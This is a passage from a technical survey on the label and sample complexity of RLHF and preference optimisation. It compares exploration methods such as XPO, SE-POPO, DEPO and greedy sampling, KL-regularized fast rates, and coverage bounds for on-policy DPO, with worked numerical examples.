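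### Comparisons that say little

We can put numbers into Theorem 3, leaving out constants and logarithms. Take d = 10, ε = 0.1 and 36 rounds.

| Reward bound B | 1/c² | Labels per round | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 26,000 | 0.9 million |
| 5 | 22,600 | 23 million | 800 million |

Ten features are also very few for a language model. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compresses a model's internal representation of a response to 512 numbers. With d = 512 and B = 1, the same formula gives about 4,300 rounds and 5.7 billion labels, about 4,000 times as many as Llama 2's developers collected. Theorem 3 is a worst-case upper bound, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how much the bound depends on c.

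The factor 1/c² comes from comparisons in which one response is far better than the other. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that it reflects a real weakness in how existing algorithms choose responses, not just in the proofs. If one response in every pair comes from π0, as in Option I, an improved policy soon wins almost every time. The labels then show that the policy is better than π0 but not how to improve it further.

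Suppose the learner has to tell apart two candidate responses with rewards 5 and 6. They win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time against an opponent with reward 0, and separating those rates by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons per candidate. Against an opponent with reward 5, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and about 33 comparisons each are enough.

This example also suggests that 1/c² is too large. Against the weak opponent, the logistic curve is about 55 times flatter over the relevant range. A 1/c² factor would imply about 55² times as many labels, but the learner needs only about 60 times as many. One-sided comparisons carry a weaker signal, but they are less noisy. A bound with 1/c instead of 1/c² would reduce the 800 million labels at B = 5 to about 5 million.

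Chen and colleagues' solution, an algorithm called SE-POPO, divides training into intervals. During each interval, one response in each pair comes from the policy being trained and the other from a fixed sampler, which is π0 at first. The policy from one interval becomes the sampler for the next. Within an interval, the aim is to win as often as possible against the sampler rather than to estimate every reward accurately.

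While the sampler is much worse than the best policy, this is an easy goal. The best policy would win almost every comparison, so a policy that wins nearly as often must be clearly better than the sampler, and the next interval starts from a reward that is higher by at least a constant. After about R_max intervals, where R_max is the largest possible difference in reward, the sampler is close enough to the best policy for comparisons to be informative. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed is of order

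d R_max⁷ log(N/δ)/ε², up to other logarithmic factors,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The policy they return is a mixture of all the policies from the last interval, so nobody has to search for the one good round.

A seventh power eventually grows more slowly than an exponential, but it starts out larger. At a reward range of 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, more than three times the 1/c² in Theorem 3. The polynomial becomes smaller only at a range of about 7, where labellers pick the better response 99.9% of the time. That can happen for questions with a single correct answer, one of the cases Chen and colleagues have in mind.

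Chen and colleagues' theorem also addresses a different problem from Theorem 3. It concerns the shortfall in plain reward, without the KL term, and requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons in an interval. With a million comparisons, β would have to be well below 0.001. Instead of a linear reward, they assume that the probability of winning is linear in known features of the pair. They show that a polynomial dependence on the reward range is possible, but they do not show it for J at an ordinary value of β.

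### Optimism inside the DPO loss

Option II of GSHF requires the learner to compute an uncertainty width and then search for the policy that maximises it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) removes both steps by adding one term to the DPO loss.

Iterative Preference Learning under a KL Constraint first shows why deliberate exploration can be necessary. Online DPO, in which the current policy writes both responses, explores only through the randomness of sampling. Suppose π0 gives a good response with reward 1 once in a million samples and otherwise gives the same bad response with reward 0. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would give the good response 99.8% of the time. But online DPO would need about 500,000 pairs, on average, before the good response appeared. Until then, every pair contains two copies of the bad response, so training doesn't change the policy,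 and its KL-regularized objective stays 0.31 below the optimum.

Xie and colleagues generalize this. For any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with two responses in which online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 short of the optimum in each of the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. The same holds for iterative DPO and for DPO on a fixed dataset. Collecting labels in rounds is therefore not enough if no round produces the response needed to find the optimum.

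This is more serious when β is small. The result covers about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but only six at β = 0.05, and it does not apply at the common value of 0.1. With a stronger penalty, greedy sampling from the latest fitted policy may be good enough.

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, is based on optimism, which means raising estimated rewards where the data leave them uncertain. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, an optimistic learner favors one under which the best policy would achieve a high value. If that reward function is right, the learner has found a good policy, and if it overrates some responses, the policy will produce them and the next labels will correct the error.

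The formula for the Gibbs policy makes this preference easy to add to DPO. Under a reward r, the best achievable value of the objective is β log Z. Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards, so we can set the average reward of responses from π0 to zero. Averaging the formula r(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z over those responses then gives

β log Z = β E_π0[log π0(y)] − β E_π0[log π(y)].

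Only the last term depends on the policy. The best achievable value is high when π gives a low probability to the responses that π0 typically produces. In each round of XPO, one response therefore comes from the current policy and the other from π0, and the next policy minimises

DPO loss + α Σ log π(y′|x),

where the sum runs over all the responses y′ that π0 has contributed so far, and α sets the strength of the optimism. In the one-in-a-million example, the new term lowers the probability of the common response, so the rare one becomes likely within a few rounds and people can label it. If it turned out to be bad, the DPO loss would begin to work against the bonus.

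The guarantee for XPO depends on coverability instead of coverage. A class of policies has coverability at most C if there is a distribution over responses such that no policy in the class gives any response more than C times its probability under that distribution. The learner does not need to know or sample from this distribution. Global coverage, which one-shot DPO needs, is the stricter requirement that π0 itself be such a distribution. In the example, coverability is at most 2, because the distribution can give each response half the time, while the constant for global coverage is one million.

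For fixed coverability, the number of labels XPO needs grows as 1/ε², no matter how poorly π0 covers the optimal policy. But Chen and colleagues point out that the bound on this number still grows exponentially with the reward range. Their objection to weak opponents also applies to XPO, because it always takes one response from π0.

Cen, Mei and colleagues independently developed a similar bonus in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024). Their bonus also favours reward functions under which the best policy has a high value. According to Xie and colleagues, the method's guarantee covers only contextual bandits with linear rewards and, unlike XPO's, depends exponentially on the KL coefficient. Xie and colleagues also cover problems in which the learner chooses one token at a time, provided each choice has a predictable result, as when a model writes text.

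SE-POPO uses the same kind of bonus, but with the policy's predicted win rate against the sampler instead of its predicted value. A win rate cannot exceed one, so once the policy is already expected to win, raising an estimated reward further adds almost nothing to the bonus.

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues objected that none of these bonuses tracks which comparisons people have already made. Their method, DEPO, brings back the uncertainty width. They take features from the last layer of a frozen language model, average them over the tokens of a response, and build the covariance matrix from all past pairs. To compute the bonus, they add a multiple of the pair's width to the reward difference and convert the sum to a predicted win rate. This rewards the policy for moving toward responses that past comparisons have not covered.

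Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on regret in win rate that still grows exponentially with the size of the reward parameters. Its exploration term is of order d√T in the worst case. If the comparisons in every round vary by at least γ in every direction of the feature space, the leading part of this term becomes √(dT/γ). Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement, but apart from logarithmic factors it is no better than the worst case. They also assume that feature differences have length at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d. At γ = 1/d the two expressions are equal, and for any smaller γ the new one is larger.

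Zhang and colleagues also run a different version of DEPO from the one they analyse. Sampling new responses during every update is slow, so they compute the bonus on recorded pairs, where the width is fixed. They add the width inside the logistic function, which is flatter for larger inputs. For a response that is about as likely as it was under π0, a larger width therefore weakens the bonus's effect on the policy, which is the opposite of what exploration requires. This theorem would therefore not explain any practical gains from DEPO.

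### The cost of finding a response to label

All of these guarantees are stated in terms of the number of labels. They leave out the computation needed to find the policy that maximises a width or minimises a loss, or to generate a response worth labelling. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) also counts the samples that an algorithm draws from the language model. It uses the objective J with Gibbs-form policies and linear features. The feedback is a numerical reward, but the main algorithm extends to comparisons.

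Let C_max be the largest value of π⋆(y|x)/π0(y|x) over all prompts and responses, and let rewards run from 0 to R_max. In this setting, online DPO can need at least on the order of

min{C_max, exp(R_max/β)}

labels, while XPO needs only about d²/ε², whatever the value of C_max. But Foster and colleagues prove that the same minimum is also a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm must draw in the worst case. This is true even if the algorithm can sample from every policy in the class, not just from π0. Exploration can remove C_max from the number of labels, but not from the number of samples.

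A learner can know which features a good response would have without having found such a response. In the one-in-a-million example, C_max is about a million, but if there were only two possible responses, the learner could write the rare one directly. The lower bound matters when there are far too many responses to list and the learner can find a good one only by continuing to sample.

The expression exp(R_max/β) limits how bad this can get. For rewards between 0 and 1, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises that limit from about 22,000 to 485 million. A weak penalty therefore makes deliberate exploration most valuable, but can also make it most resource-intensive.

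A developer may still accept the trade because, as Foster and colleagues point out, labels are often scarcer than computation. They have to come from people or from a slow program, such as a formal proof checker. Foster and colleagues designed their algorithm, SpannerSampling, for this case. It uses samples from π0 to narrow the search for informative responses and needs rewards for only two responses per prompt. The number of labels is polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε, and the number of samples is polynomial in C_max and the number of labels. Both numbers are manageable if π0 has a reasonable chance of producing what the optimal policy would.

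XPO has no such guarantee on computation. Its bonus makes the loss non-convex, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can minimise it in polynomial time, even for linear features and a small number of responses. Foster and colleagues also prove a more general limit on methods that explore only by sampling from a sequence of trained policies in the class, as XPO and other modified versions of DPO do. No such method can be efficient in both labels and computation in every case, even when C_max is small. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by using extra computation when it generates responses, so its exploration distribution need not match any policy in the class. These are worst-case results, and ordinary gradient descent on the XPO loss may still work well on real language models.

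Exploring token by token, instead of one whole response at a time, can reduce the number of samples needed. If the optimal policy makes each of a response's 20 tokens twice as likely as π0 does, it makes the whole response about a million times as likely. Foster and colleagues show that with token-by-token exploration, the number of samples can depend on the ratio for single tokens instead of the ratio for whole responses. Their result assumes that the best value achievable from each partial response, and not only the reward, is linear in known features.

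## How the KL penalty changes the number of labels needed

Most of the guarantees so far require a number of labels that grows as 1/ε², just as in bandit problems without a KL penalty. Reducing the shortfall ε to a tenth then takes a hundred times as many labels. Since late 2024, several groups have proved that the number can grow as 1/ε instead, because the penalty makes small errors in the reward much less harmful.

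### Why small reward errors cost so little

The proof of the faster rate starts from the earlier identity that any policy π falls short of the Gibbs optimum π⋆ by exactly β KL(π‖π⋆). *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves the same identity for multi-step problems, where the divergence is between the two policies' distributions over whole action sequences.

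Suppose a developer estimates the reward as r̂ and trains toward its Gibbs policy π̂. Write f = r̂ − r for the error on each response. Since π̂(y) is proportional to π⋆(y) exp(f(y)/β), the shortfall is

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = β log E_π̂[exp(−(f − E_π̂[f])/β)].

When f is small compared with β, we can expand the exponential. The linear term averages to zero, and the quadratic term gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≈ Var_π̂(f)/(2β),

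where the variance is over responses drawn from π̂. Liu also proves an exact version: if the errors on any two responses differ by at most β, the shortfall is at most ¾ Var_π̂(f)/β. A variance is never larger than the mean squared error, so the shortfall is at most of the order of the squared reward error divided by β.

The linear term vanishes because J is flat at its maximum, so a small change of policy there barely lowers J. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, an error of 0.02 in the gap makes the greedy policy lose 0.01, but the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1 loses only 0.0005. In general, with an error of e in the gap between two responses, the greedy policy can lose up to e, but the Gibbs policy loses at most e²/(8β). Reducing e to a tenth therefore reduces the Gibbs policy's largest possible loss to a hundredth.

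With n informative labels, the typical reward error shrinks as 1/√n, so its square shrinks as 1/n. Reaching accuracy ε then takes about 1/(βε) labels instead of 1/ε². Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.01 that is 100 labels if β = 1 and 1,000 if β = 0.1, instead of 10,000. The number of labels falls by a factor of β/ε, so there is no reduction when ε is as large as β.

Xiong and colleagues missed this reduction in labels because they bounded the shortfall by the uncertainty width rather than its square. But squaring the error is not enough for a proof, because the formula takes the variance over responses from π̂, and the labels may concern quite different responses.

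### A two-stage method that relies on coverage

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gave the first 1/ε guarantee for this problem, for both numerical ratings and Bradley-Terry comparisons. The paper assumes that the true reward is one of N candidate functions (or that N functions closely approximate the whole class) and that π0 covers this class, meaning that if two candidates have a root-mean-square disagreement of s on π0's responses, they disagree by at most Ds on any response. For a linear reward with d features, D² is of order d for the best possible π0. If only one response in a million has some important feature, D² can be about a million.

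The learner first labels responses from π0 until it knows every reward to within about β, which takes on the order of D²/β² labels. Errors of at most β change any response's probability by a factor of at most e², or about 7, so the Gibbs policy for this first estimate already resembles π⋆. In the second stage, the learner samples from that policy, and the new labels concern the responses that matter for the variance. The total is of order

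max{D²/β², 1/(βε)} log N.

If all the labels came from π0, the same reasoning would give D²/(βε) instead of the maximum. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the two-stage expression is 10,000 and the expression for π0 alone is one million. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison suggests a benefit from the second stage but does not prove one.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for numerical ratings. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm needs at least on the order of

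min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} log N

labels on some problem. This includes algorithms that choose each response after seeing all earlier ratings. Working in rounds therefore cannot improve the exponent any further.

### Logarithmic regret with optimism

The coverage assumption is hard to defend for a language model. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes it for numerical rewards between 0 and 1, observed with noise. In each round, the learner fits the reward, adds an uncertainty bonus, and samples from the Gibbs policy for the sum.

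The shortfall is at most 1/β times the mean squared error under the Gibbs policy for some reward between the estimate and the truth. The learner cannot sample from this policy because it does not know it. The bonus solves this problem by raising the estimate. If the estimate is at least as high as the truth for every response, moving the reward from the truth toward the estimate shifts probability to the responses whose rewards are most overestimated. The mean squared error is therefore largest under the Gibbs policy for the estimate itself, which the learner does sample from, so new data soon correct any error that adds substantially to the shortfall.

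The resulting regret over T rounds is of order

d_E log(NT)/β,

where d_E is the eluder dimension, which for linear rewards is about d log T. The regret grows with log T because the shortfall in round t is roughly proportional to 1/t, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about log T. Xiong and colleagues' regret bound grows as √T. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, although the constants in front also matter.

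Zhao and colleagues motivate their work by noting that developers of models such as DeepSeek-R1 got large improvements within thousands of training steps, far fewer than in older applications of deep reinforcement learning. This would be consistent with a 1/ε rate, but also with the models' extensive pretraining.

Their theorem does not cover comparisons, although they expect the extension to be straightforward. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, carry it out for Bradley-Terry labels. To protect the labellers, a random mechanism flips each answer with a known probability before the learner sees it. With no flipping, the regret is of order

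exp(2B) d_E log(NT)/β,

where B is the largest possible reward. The exponential again comes from one-sided comparisons. If the mechanism flips 27% of the labels, the bound grows by a factor of about 4.7. The regret is that of the optimistic policy, which writes one of the two responses in each pair. Wu and colleagues warn that the algorithm is often computationally intractable for large reward classes, and they run experiments only on their offline method.

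### Exploring without a bonus

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) drop the bonus. Their learner fits a reward to all past comparisons and computes the Gibbs policy for that reward. It then draws one response from this policy and another from π0 for the next comparison. They call this greedy sampling because it uses the estimated reward unmodified. Unlike the greedy policy in ordinary bandit theory, it still chooses responses at random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the regret of greedy sampling also grows only logarithmically with T, and they prove a similar result for preferences that fit no reward function.

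This works because a Gibbs policy can never abandon a response that π0 gives. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then for every response y and every estimated reward,

exp(−1/β) ≤ π̂(y)/π0(y) ≤ exp(1/β).

In the earlier example, π0 gives the good response 1% of the time. If the estimate swaps the two rewards, the Gibbs policy for that estimate at β = 1 still gives the good response about once in 270 answers, so new labels soon reveal the error. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the good response only about once in 2.2 million answers.

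Wu and colleagues' bounds still contain the eluder dimension, which can be very large for a rich class of reward functions. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove it, first for numerical rewards. By the inequality above, the probabilities that two Gibbs policies give to a response differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β). The current estimate's squared error under any Gibbs policy is therefore at most exp(2/β) times its squared error under each policy used in the past. Because the estimate fits the past data, its squared errors under those policies add up to at most the order of log(NT). Averaging over the t − 1 earlier rounds gives a current error of order exp(2/β) log(NT)/(t − 1), and summing over rounds gives regret of order

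(exp(2/β)/β) log T log(NT).

Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for Bradley-Terry comparisons, using Wu and colleagues' algorithm. Without the eluder dimension, the bound still depends on the size of the reward class through log N. For a linear reward, log N is roughly proportional to the number of features.

The guarantees are easier to compare as numbers of labels. The last column leaves out logarithms of T and of 1/ε.

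| Result | Labels | Choice of responses | Labels for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | Ratings or comparisons | π0, then a first Gibbs policy | max{D²/β², 1/(βε)} log N |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | Ratings | Optimism | d_E log N/(βε) |
| Wu and colleagues, without label flipping | Comparisons | Optimism | exp(2B) d_E log N/(βε) |
| Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling | Comparisons | Greedy sampling and π0 | exp(2/β) d_E log N/(βε) |
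| Wang and colleagues | Ratings, or comparisons with π0 | Greedy sampling | exp(2/β) log N/(βε) |

### What greedy sampling costs at a small β

All these bounds grow as 1/ε, but those for greedy sampling also contain exp(2/β). The next table shows how quickly this factor grows as β shrinks. The last column gives the number of features above which greedy sampling has a smaller bound than optimism. It assumes numerical rewards that are linear in the features and ignores constants.

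| β | exp(2/β)/β | Features above which the greedy bound is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 110,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 billion | 485 million |

At β = 1, greedy sampling has the better guarantee for almost any realistic reward class. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, its guarantee requires five billion labels, far too many even before counting the other factors. Optimism has a much better guarantee at this β, and as β approaches zero, its regret bound levels off at about √(d_E T), the usual rate without a KL penalty.

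For general preferences, Wang and colleagues found an even larger hidden constant in the earlier proof. This constant contains the term exp(9/β)/β³, which is about 10^42 at β = 0.1. Their own bound replaces that term with exp(3/β)/β.

Some of this exponential growth in labels is probably unavoidable, since Foster and colleagues' lower bound for online DPO, a closely related method without a bonus, can also reach the order of exp(1/β). But at β = 0.1 that is only about 22,000 labels, so the gap between the known lower and upper bounds is still very large.

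Wang and colleagues compare greedy sampling with the optimistic algorithm in a simulation with numerical rewards, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They run each method for 5,000 rounds at ten values of β from 2 down to 0.0005, and average the results over ten random seeds. Greedy sampling has much lower regret when the penalty is strong or moderate. The optimistic algorithm does better when the penalty is weak, because greedy sampling can then get stuck on a poor response.

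The results match Wang and colleagues' theory in direction, but less closely than they say, because the theory does not explain all of greedy sampling's lead. With only nine combinations of prompt and response, the eluder dimension is at most about 75, and the bounds favour greedy sampling only when β is above roughly 0.9. Its lead seems to extend well below that value, probably because the optimistic bonus is larger than such a small problem needs. The simulation does not include comparisons or a language model, so it is weak evidence of where the crossover would be in RLHF.

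### Where the fast rate gives way to the slow one

Two papers from 2026 find the best possible rates for simpler problems, up to logarithmic factors. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study S prompts with A possible responses each. The learner receives a fixed dataset of n responses from π0 with noisy numerical rewards. It may treat every response separately, with no features in common. Let C⋆ be the largest value of π⋆(y|x)/π0(y|x), the same quantity as C_max earlier. A pessimistic algorithm then has a shortfall of order

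- SAC⋆/(βn) when n is above about SAC⋆/β²
- √(SAC⋆/n) when n is below it.

Ji and colleagues prove matching lower bounds in both cases. The two expressions meet when the shortfall is about β, so the number of samples needed is of order

SAC⋆/(ε max{ε, β}).

If SAC⋆ = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the learner needs about 100,000 samples to reduce the shortfall to 0.1 at the slow rate. Reaching 0.01 takes about one million samples in total, compared with ten million if the slow rate continued.

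When the KL penalty is strong, π⋆ spreads its probability over many responses, and the learner has to estimate all of their rewards well because the small losses add up. When the penalty is weak, the problem is close to an ordinary bandit, where the learner mainly has to find the best responses.

Liu finds the same pattern in problems with many steps. There the learner knows the rewards but not how actions change the situation, and it can request a sample of what follows any action in any situation. With K such combinations and an effective horizon of H steps, the number of samples needed is of order

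KH³/(ε max{ε, β}),

for ε not too large compared with H and H²/β. The best earlier guarantee with a 1/ε rate contained H⁵. In simulations with H = 40, Liu measured a shortfall that fell as 1/√N at first, where N is the number of samples per combination, and as 1/N once N passed about H³/β². From 100 to 30 million samples, it stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve.

These simulations confirm the switch between rates, but Liu's sample counts do not carry over to RLHF. Liu assumes the reward is known, whereas an RLHF developer does not know it. The developer does already know the dynamics, because each new state is the previous text plus the token the model just wrote.

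The switch also limits how useful the fast rate is to a developer who cares about plain reward and uses the penalty only as a tool. Liu points out that the regularised optimum can fall short in plain reward by an amount proportional to β. To guarantee a plain-reward shortfall of at most ε, the developer must in general choose a β of order ε or smaller, which brings back the 1/ε² rate. The 1/ε rate applies to matching the Gibbs policy at a fixed β, which is easier than finding the best response.

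### The same rate from a fixed dataset

Ji and colleagues' result already shows that a learner can reach the 1/ε rate without collecting anything new. The same is true for human comparisons. Wu and colleagues' offline method applies pessimism to Bradley-Terry labels on pairs from π0. Without label flipping, its shortfall is of order

exp(B) D⋆² log N/(βn),

where D⋆² measures how well π0's responses cover those of π⋆ alone. Combined with the lower bound for algorithms that choose responses adaptively, these results mean that one-shot training and training in rounds have the same best exponent. The fast rate is therefore no argument for iteration by itself.

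The guarantee for greedy sampling even looks better offline than online. Ji and colleagues list the offline bound as exp(1/β) log N/(βn), while the online bound has exp(2/β) in place of exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, exp(1/β)/β is about 220,000 and exp(2/β)/β is about 4.9 billion. The factors differ because any Gibbs policy is within a factor of exp(1/β) of π0, but two Gibbs policies can be a factor of exp(2/β) apart. The online proof allows for that worst case in every round, even though the policies sampled late in training should be close to π⋆. The larger factor is therefore not evidence that new responses are less useful than old ones, but the theorem also can't show a benefit from better sampled policies, because it ignores how they improve.

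In these results, training on a fixed dataset differs from online training in its dependence on coverage. For one prompt, Ji and colleagues' lower bound means that a dataset from π0 must contain on the order of AC⋆/(βε) samples in the worst case. They also cite an online algorithm with regret of order (A/β) log² T, which corresponds to about A/(βε) samples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the fixed dataset needs C⋆ times as many. In the example where π0 gives the good response 1% of the time and π⋆ gives it 60%, C⋆ is 60.

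This is a proved disadvantage for training on π0's responses alone, at least with numerical rewards and a list of possible responses. But it does not prove that rounds are necessary. As with linear rewards, a single planned batch would do as well, since trying each of the A responses equally often also takes only about A/(βε) samples. However, no one can list every text that a language model might write, so a developer who wants more of the responses that π⋆ favours has to get them from a model that already produces them more often than π0 does.

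## Why resampling from the current model can beat a fixed dataset

After one round of training, the current policy is usually such a model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, by Kim, Yun and colleagues, uses this idea in a theorem about the simplest form of iterative DPO, in which the current policy generates both responses in every pair, with no exploration bonus or enhancer. Kim and colleagues argue that training on a large enough batch produces a policy whose responses cover the target better, which makes the next batch more informative.

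In the two-response example with β = 0.2, π0 gives the good response 1% of the time and the optimal policy gives it 60% of the time. A comparison is informative only if the pair contains both responses, which happens in 2% of pairs from π0 and 48% of pairs from the optimal policy.

Suppose people label 1,000 pairs from π0. About 20 contain both responses, enough to estimate the reward gap of 1 with a standard error of about 0.5. If the estimate comes out at 0.5, the new policy gives the good response only 11% of the time, far from the target. But a second batch of 1,000 pairs, sampled from this policy, has about 195 that contain both responses, which reduces the standard error to 0.16. A third batch has roughly 480, which reduces it to 0.10. Reaching the same precision with pairs from π0 would take about 24,000 labels instead of 3,000.

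### What one round achieves

Kim and colleagues prove this for policies of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩),

where the features have length at most 1 and θ has length at most R. The target π⋆ has parameters θ⋆, which are the reward's parameters divided by β. If the reward's parameters have length at most 1, then R = 1/β, so R = 5 corresponds to β = 0.2.

In the paper, a policy covers the target π⋆ with constant C if, in every direction of the feature space, the features' variance under π⋆ is at most C times their variance under that policy. In the two-response example, where one feature distinguishes the responses, the variance is 0.0099 under π0 and 0.24 under π⋆, so C is about 24. Let C(r) be the largest constant needed by any policy whose parameters are within distance r of θ⋆. It equals 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds exp(2r).

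Suppose the current policy is within distance r_k of the target and people label n pairs from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the next policy is within distance r_{k+1}, where

r_{k+1}² = A C(r_k)/n and A = 52 exp(4βR) d log(9βRn/δ)/(λβ²),

as long as r_{k+1} is no larger than R or 1/(2β). The constant λ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction under π⋆.

The proof starts from the fact that DPO is a maximum-likelihood fit. With n labels, its predicted win probabilities on pairs from the current policy have a mean squared error of order d/n. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts this to an error in reward differences and contributes a factor of exp(4βR). For two independent responses, the mean squared error in the reward difference is twice the variance of the error in a single reward. Coverage limits how much larger that variance can be under π⋆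 than under the current policy, and a factor of 1/λ converts the result to a distance between parameters.

### How the errors shrink over several rounds

When every batch has the same size, only C(r_k) changes from one round to the next. If R = 5 and C(r) = 4^r, coverage starts at about 1,000. Suppose each batch is just large enough for the first to reduce the distance bound from 5 to 2.5. C then falls to 32, and the next three batches reduce the bound to 0.44, 0.11 and 0.084. With pairs from π0, C would stay at about 1,000, and reaching 0.084 would take about 880 batches instead of four.

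Theorem 3.2 gives the general result. After K rounds of n labels each, with high probability,

KL(π_K‖π⋆) ≤ ‖θ_K − θ⋆‖² ≤ max{e²A/(η²n), R²η^(2K)}.

Here η is any number between 0 and 1, and the logarithm in A has an extra factor of K. The batch size must exceed a threshold proportional to C(R)/η². The second term then falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and the first term depends on the batch size but no longer on coverage.

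The theorem also requires √C(r) to be convex in r, which rules out coverage that stays poor until the policy has almost reached the target. This condition is mild because the general limit exp(2r) satisfies it and can replace C(r). The algorithm fits each policy to only the latest batch, so a developer might do better by keeping the earlier labels.

Equal batches are also wasteful. In the example with C(r) = 4^r, if reducing the bound from 5 to 2.5 takes 1,000 labels, the next two halvings take 125 and 88. The number then rises because the remaining error is small, and the sixth halving takes about 1,240. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters. If C(r) grows fast enough, the total is then of the same order as the first and last batches combined.

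### The limit for any learner that samples only from π0

The figure of 880 batches comes from an upper bound, which a better one-shot algorithm might beat. But Theorem 2.2 shows that in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage if all its pairs come from π0.

In one construction behind the theorem, π0 almost always gives the same response, while the target gives all responses about equally often. With R = 10 and 100 rare responses, π0 gives the common response 98.8% of the time. Nearly 98% of its pairs contain that response twice, and any particular rare response appears in only about one pair in 4,000. Many possible targets differ slightly in how they rank the rare responses, and the labels contain too little information to distinguish them. Therefore, for every algorithm, including pessimistic ones and χPO, there is a target for which the distance is at least of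 order √(C(R)/n).

Earlier lower bounds, such as the one by Xie and colleagues, concern how long a learner may wait before a good response first appears. Theorem 2.2 also limits how fast the error can fall after that. If the dataset comes from another model, that model's coverage replaces π0's.

Reaching distance ε from a fixed dataset therefore takes at least on the order of C(R)/ε² labels. For on-policy DPO with R = 1/β, Kim and colleagues give a total of order

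max{R²/ε², C(R) log(R/ε)},

up to other logarithmic factors. With C(R) = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the leading terms are 100,000 labels for the fixed dataset and about 3,900 for on-policy DPO. The on-policy figure leaves out a logarithm. Each batch must have at least R²/ε² = 2,500 labels, and log(R/ε) is about 3.9 rounds, which makes about 9,800 labels in total.

Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation in overhead because the factor multiplying coverage falls from 1/ε² to log(1/ε). The total still includes R²/ε², so it does not shrink exponentially. At ε = 0.01, the leading terms are 10 million for the fixed dataset and 250,000 for on-policy DPO. Both grow as 1/ε² as ε shrinks further, so on-policy DPO's advantage stays at 40-fold.

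The constants matter even more. With R = 5 and βR = 1, the factor 52 exp(4βR) is about 2,800. Multiplying it by R²/ε² gives 7.1 million labels at ε = 0.1, even before counting the dimension, λ and logarithms. The lower bound for the fixed dataset is 100,000 labels, though its own constant is unspecified. Coverage would have to exceed about 71,000 before the theorem could prove any advantage for on-policy DPO.

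Coverage can reach that level, since C(R) grows like exp(R) in the construction above. It overtakes 2,800R² when R is about 14 (β of about 0.07). The separation therefore holds when the penalty is weak and π0 covers the target badly, but the proof does not establish the savings in the numerical example. The constant 2,800 probably reflects the proof technique more than it reflects DPO.

The 1/ε² in these bounds is consistent with the faster 1/ε rate from the previous section because ε is now a distance between parameters. The KL divergence is at most ε², and the shortfall in J is β times the KL divergence, so the number of labels grows as one over the error when the error is measured by KL divergence or by J. For example, at β = 0.2, a distance of 0.1 guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.002.

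With on-policy sampling, the bound still depends partly on coverage, because the first batch comes from π0 and must be at least of order C(R). The one-in-a-million response from the earlier example therefore remains just as hard to find.

### When the optimal policy has little variety

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the two-response example gives the good response 99.6% of the time. Only 0.9% of pairs sampled from it contain both responses, compared with 2% of pairs from π0. On-policy sampling still helps at first, because both responses become common as the policy's rate of good responses rises from 1% to 99.6%. But near the optimal policy, each batch becomes less informative, and pairs from π0 would be about twice as useful.

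This weakness appears in the one-step bound as 1/λ, which is about 4 at β = 0.2 and 224 at β = 0.1. Parameter distance overstates the harm, since a wrong estimate of the gap barely affects J if the policy almost never gives the bad response. Still, pairs from π0 would be better here even for J. Resampling has a lasting advantage only if the target itself gives a variety of responses that people can usefully compare. These responses need not all answer the same prompt, because Kim and colleagues average the variance over prompts.

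### Designing half of the comparisons in advance

Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler whose guarantee depends on neither coverage nor λ. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses that the developer computes before training.

*Iterative Preference Learning under a KL Constraint* builds this distribution in two steps. The first step chooses probabilities for the responses to each prompt to minimise the largest uncertainty about any response's features relative to their average. By a version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, the square of that uncertainty can be as low as d for a single prompt. The second step chooses how often to use each prompt. The combined design guarantees a squared uncertainty of at most d², and it is an open question whether d is possible for all prompts at once.

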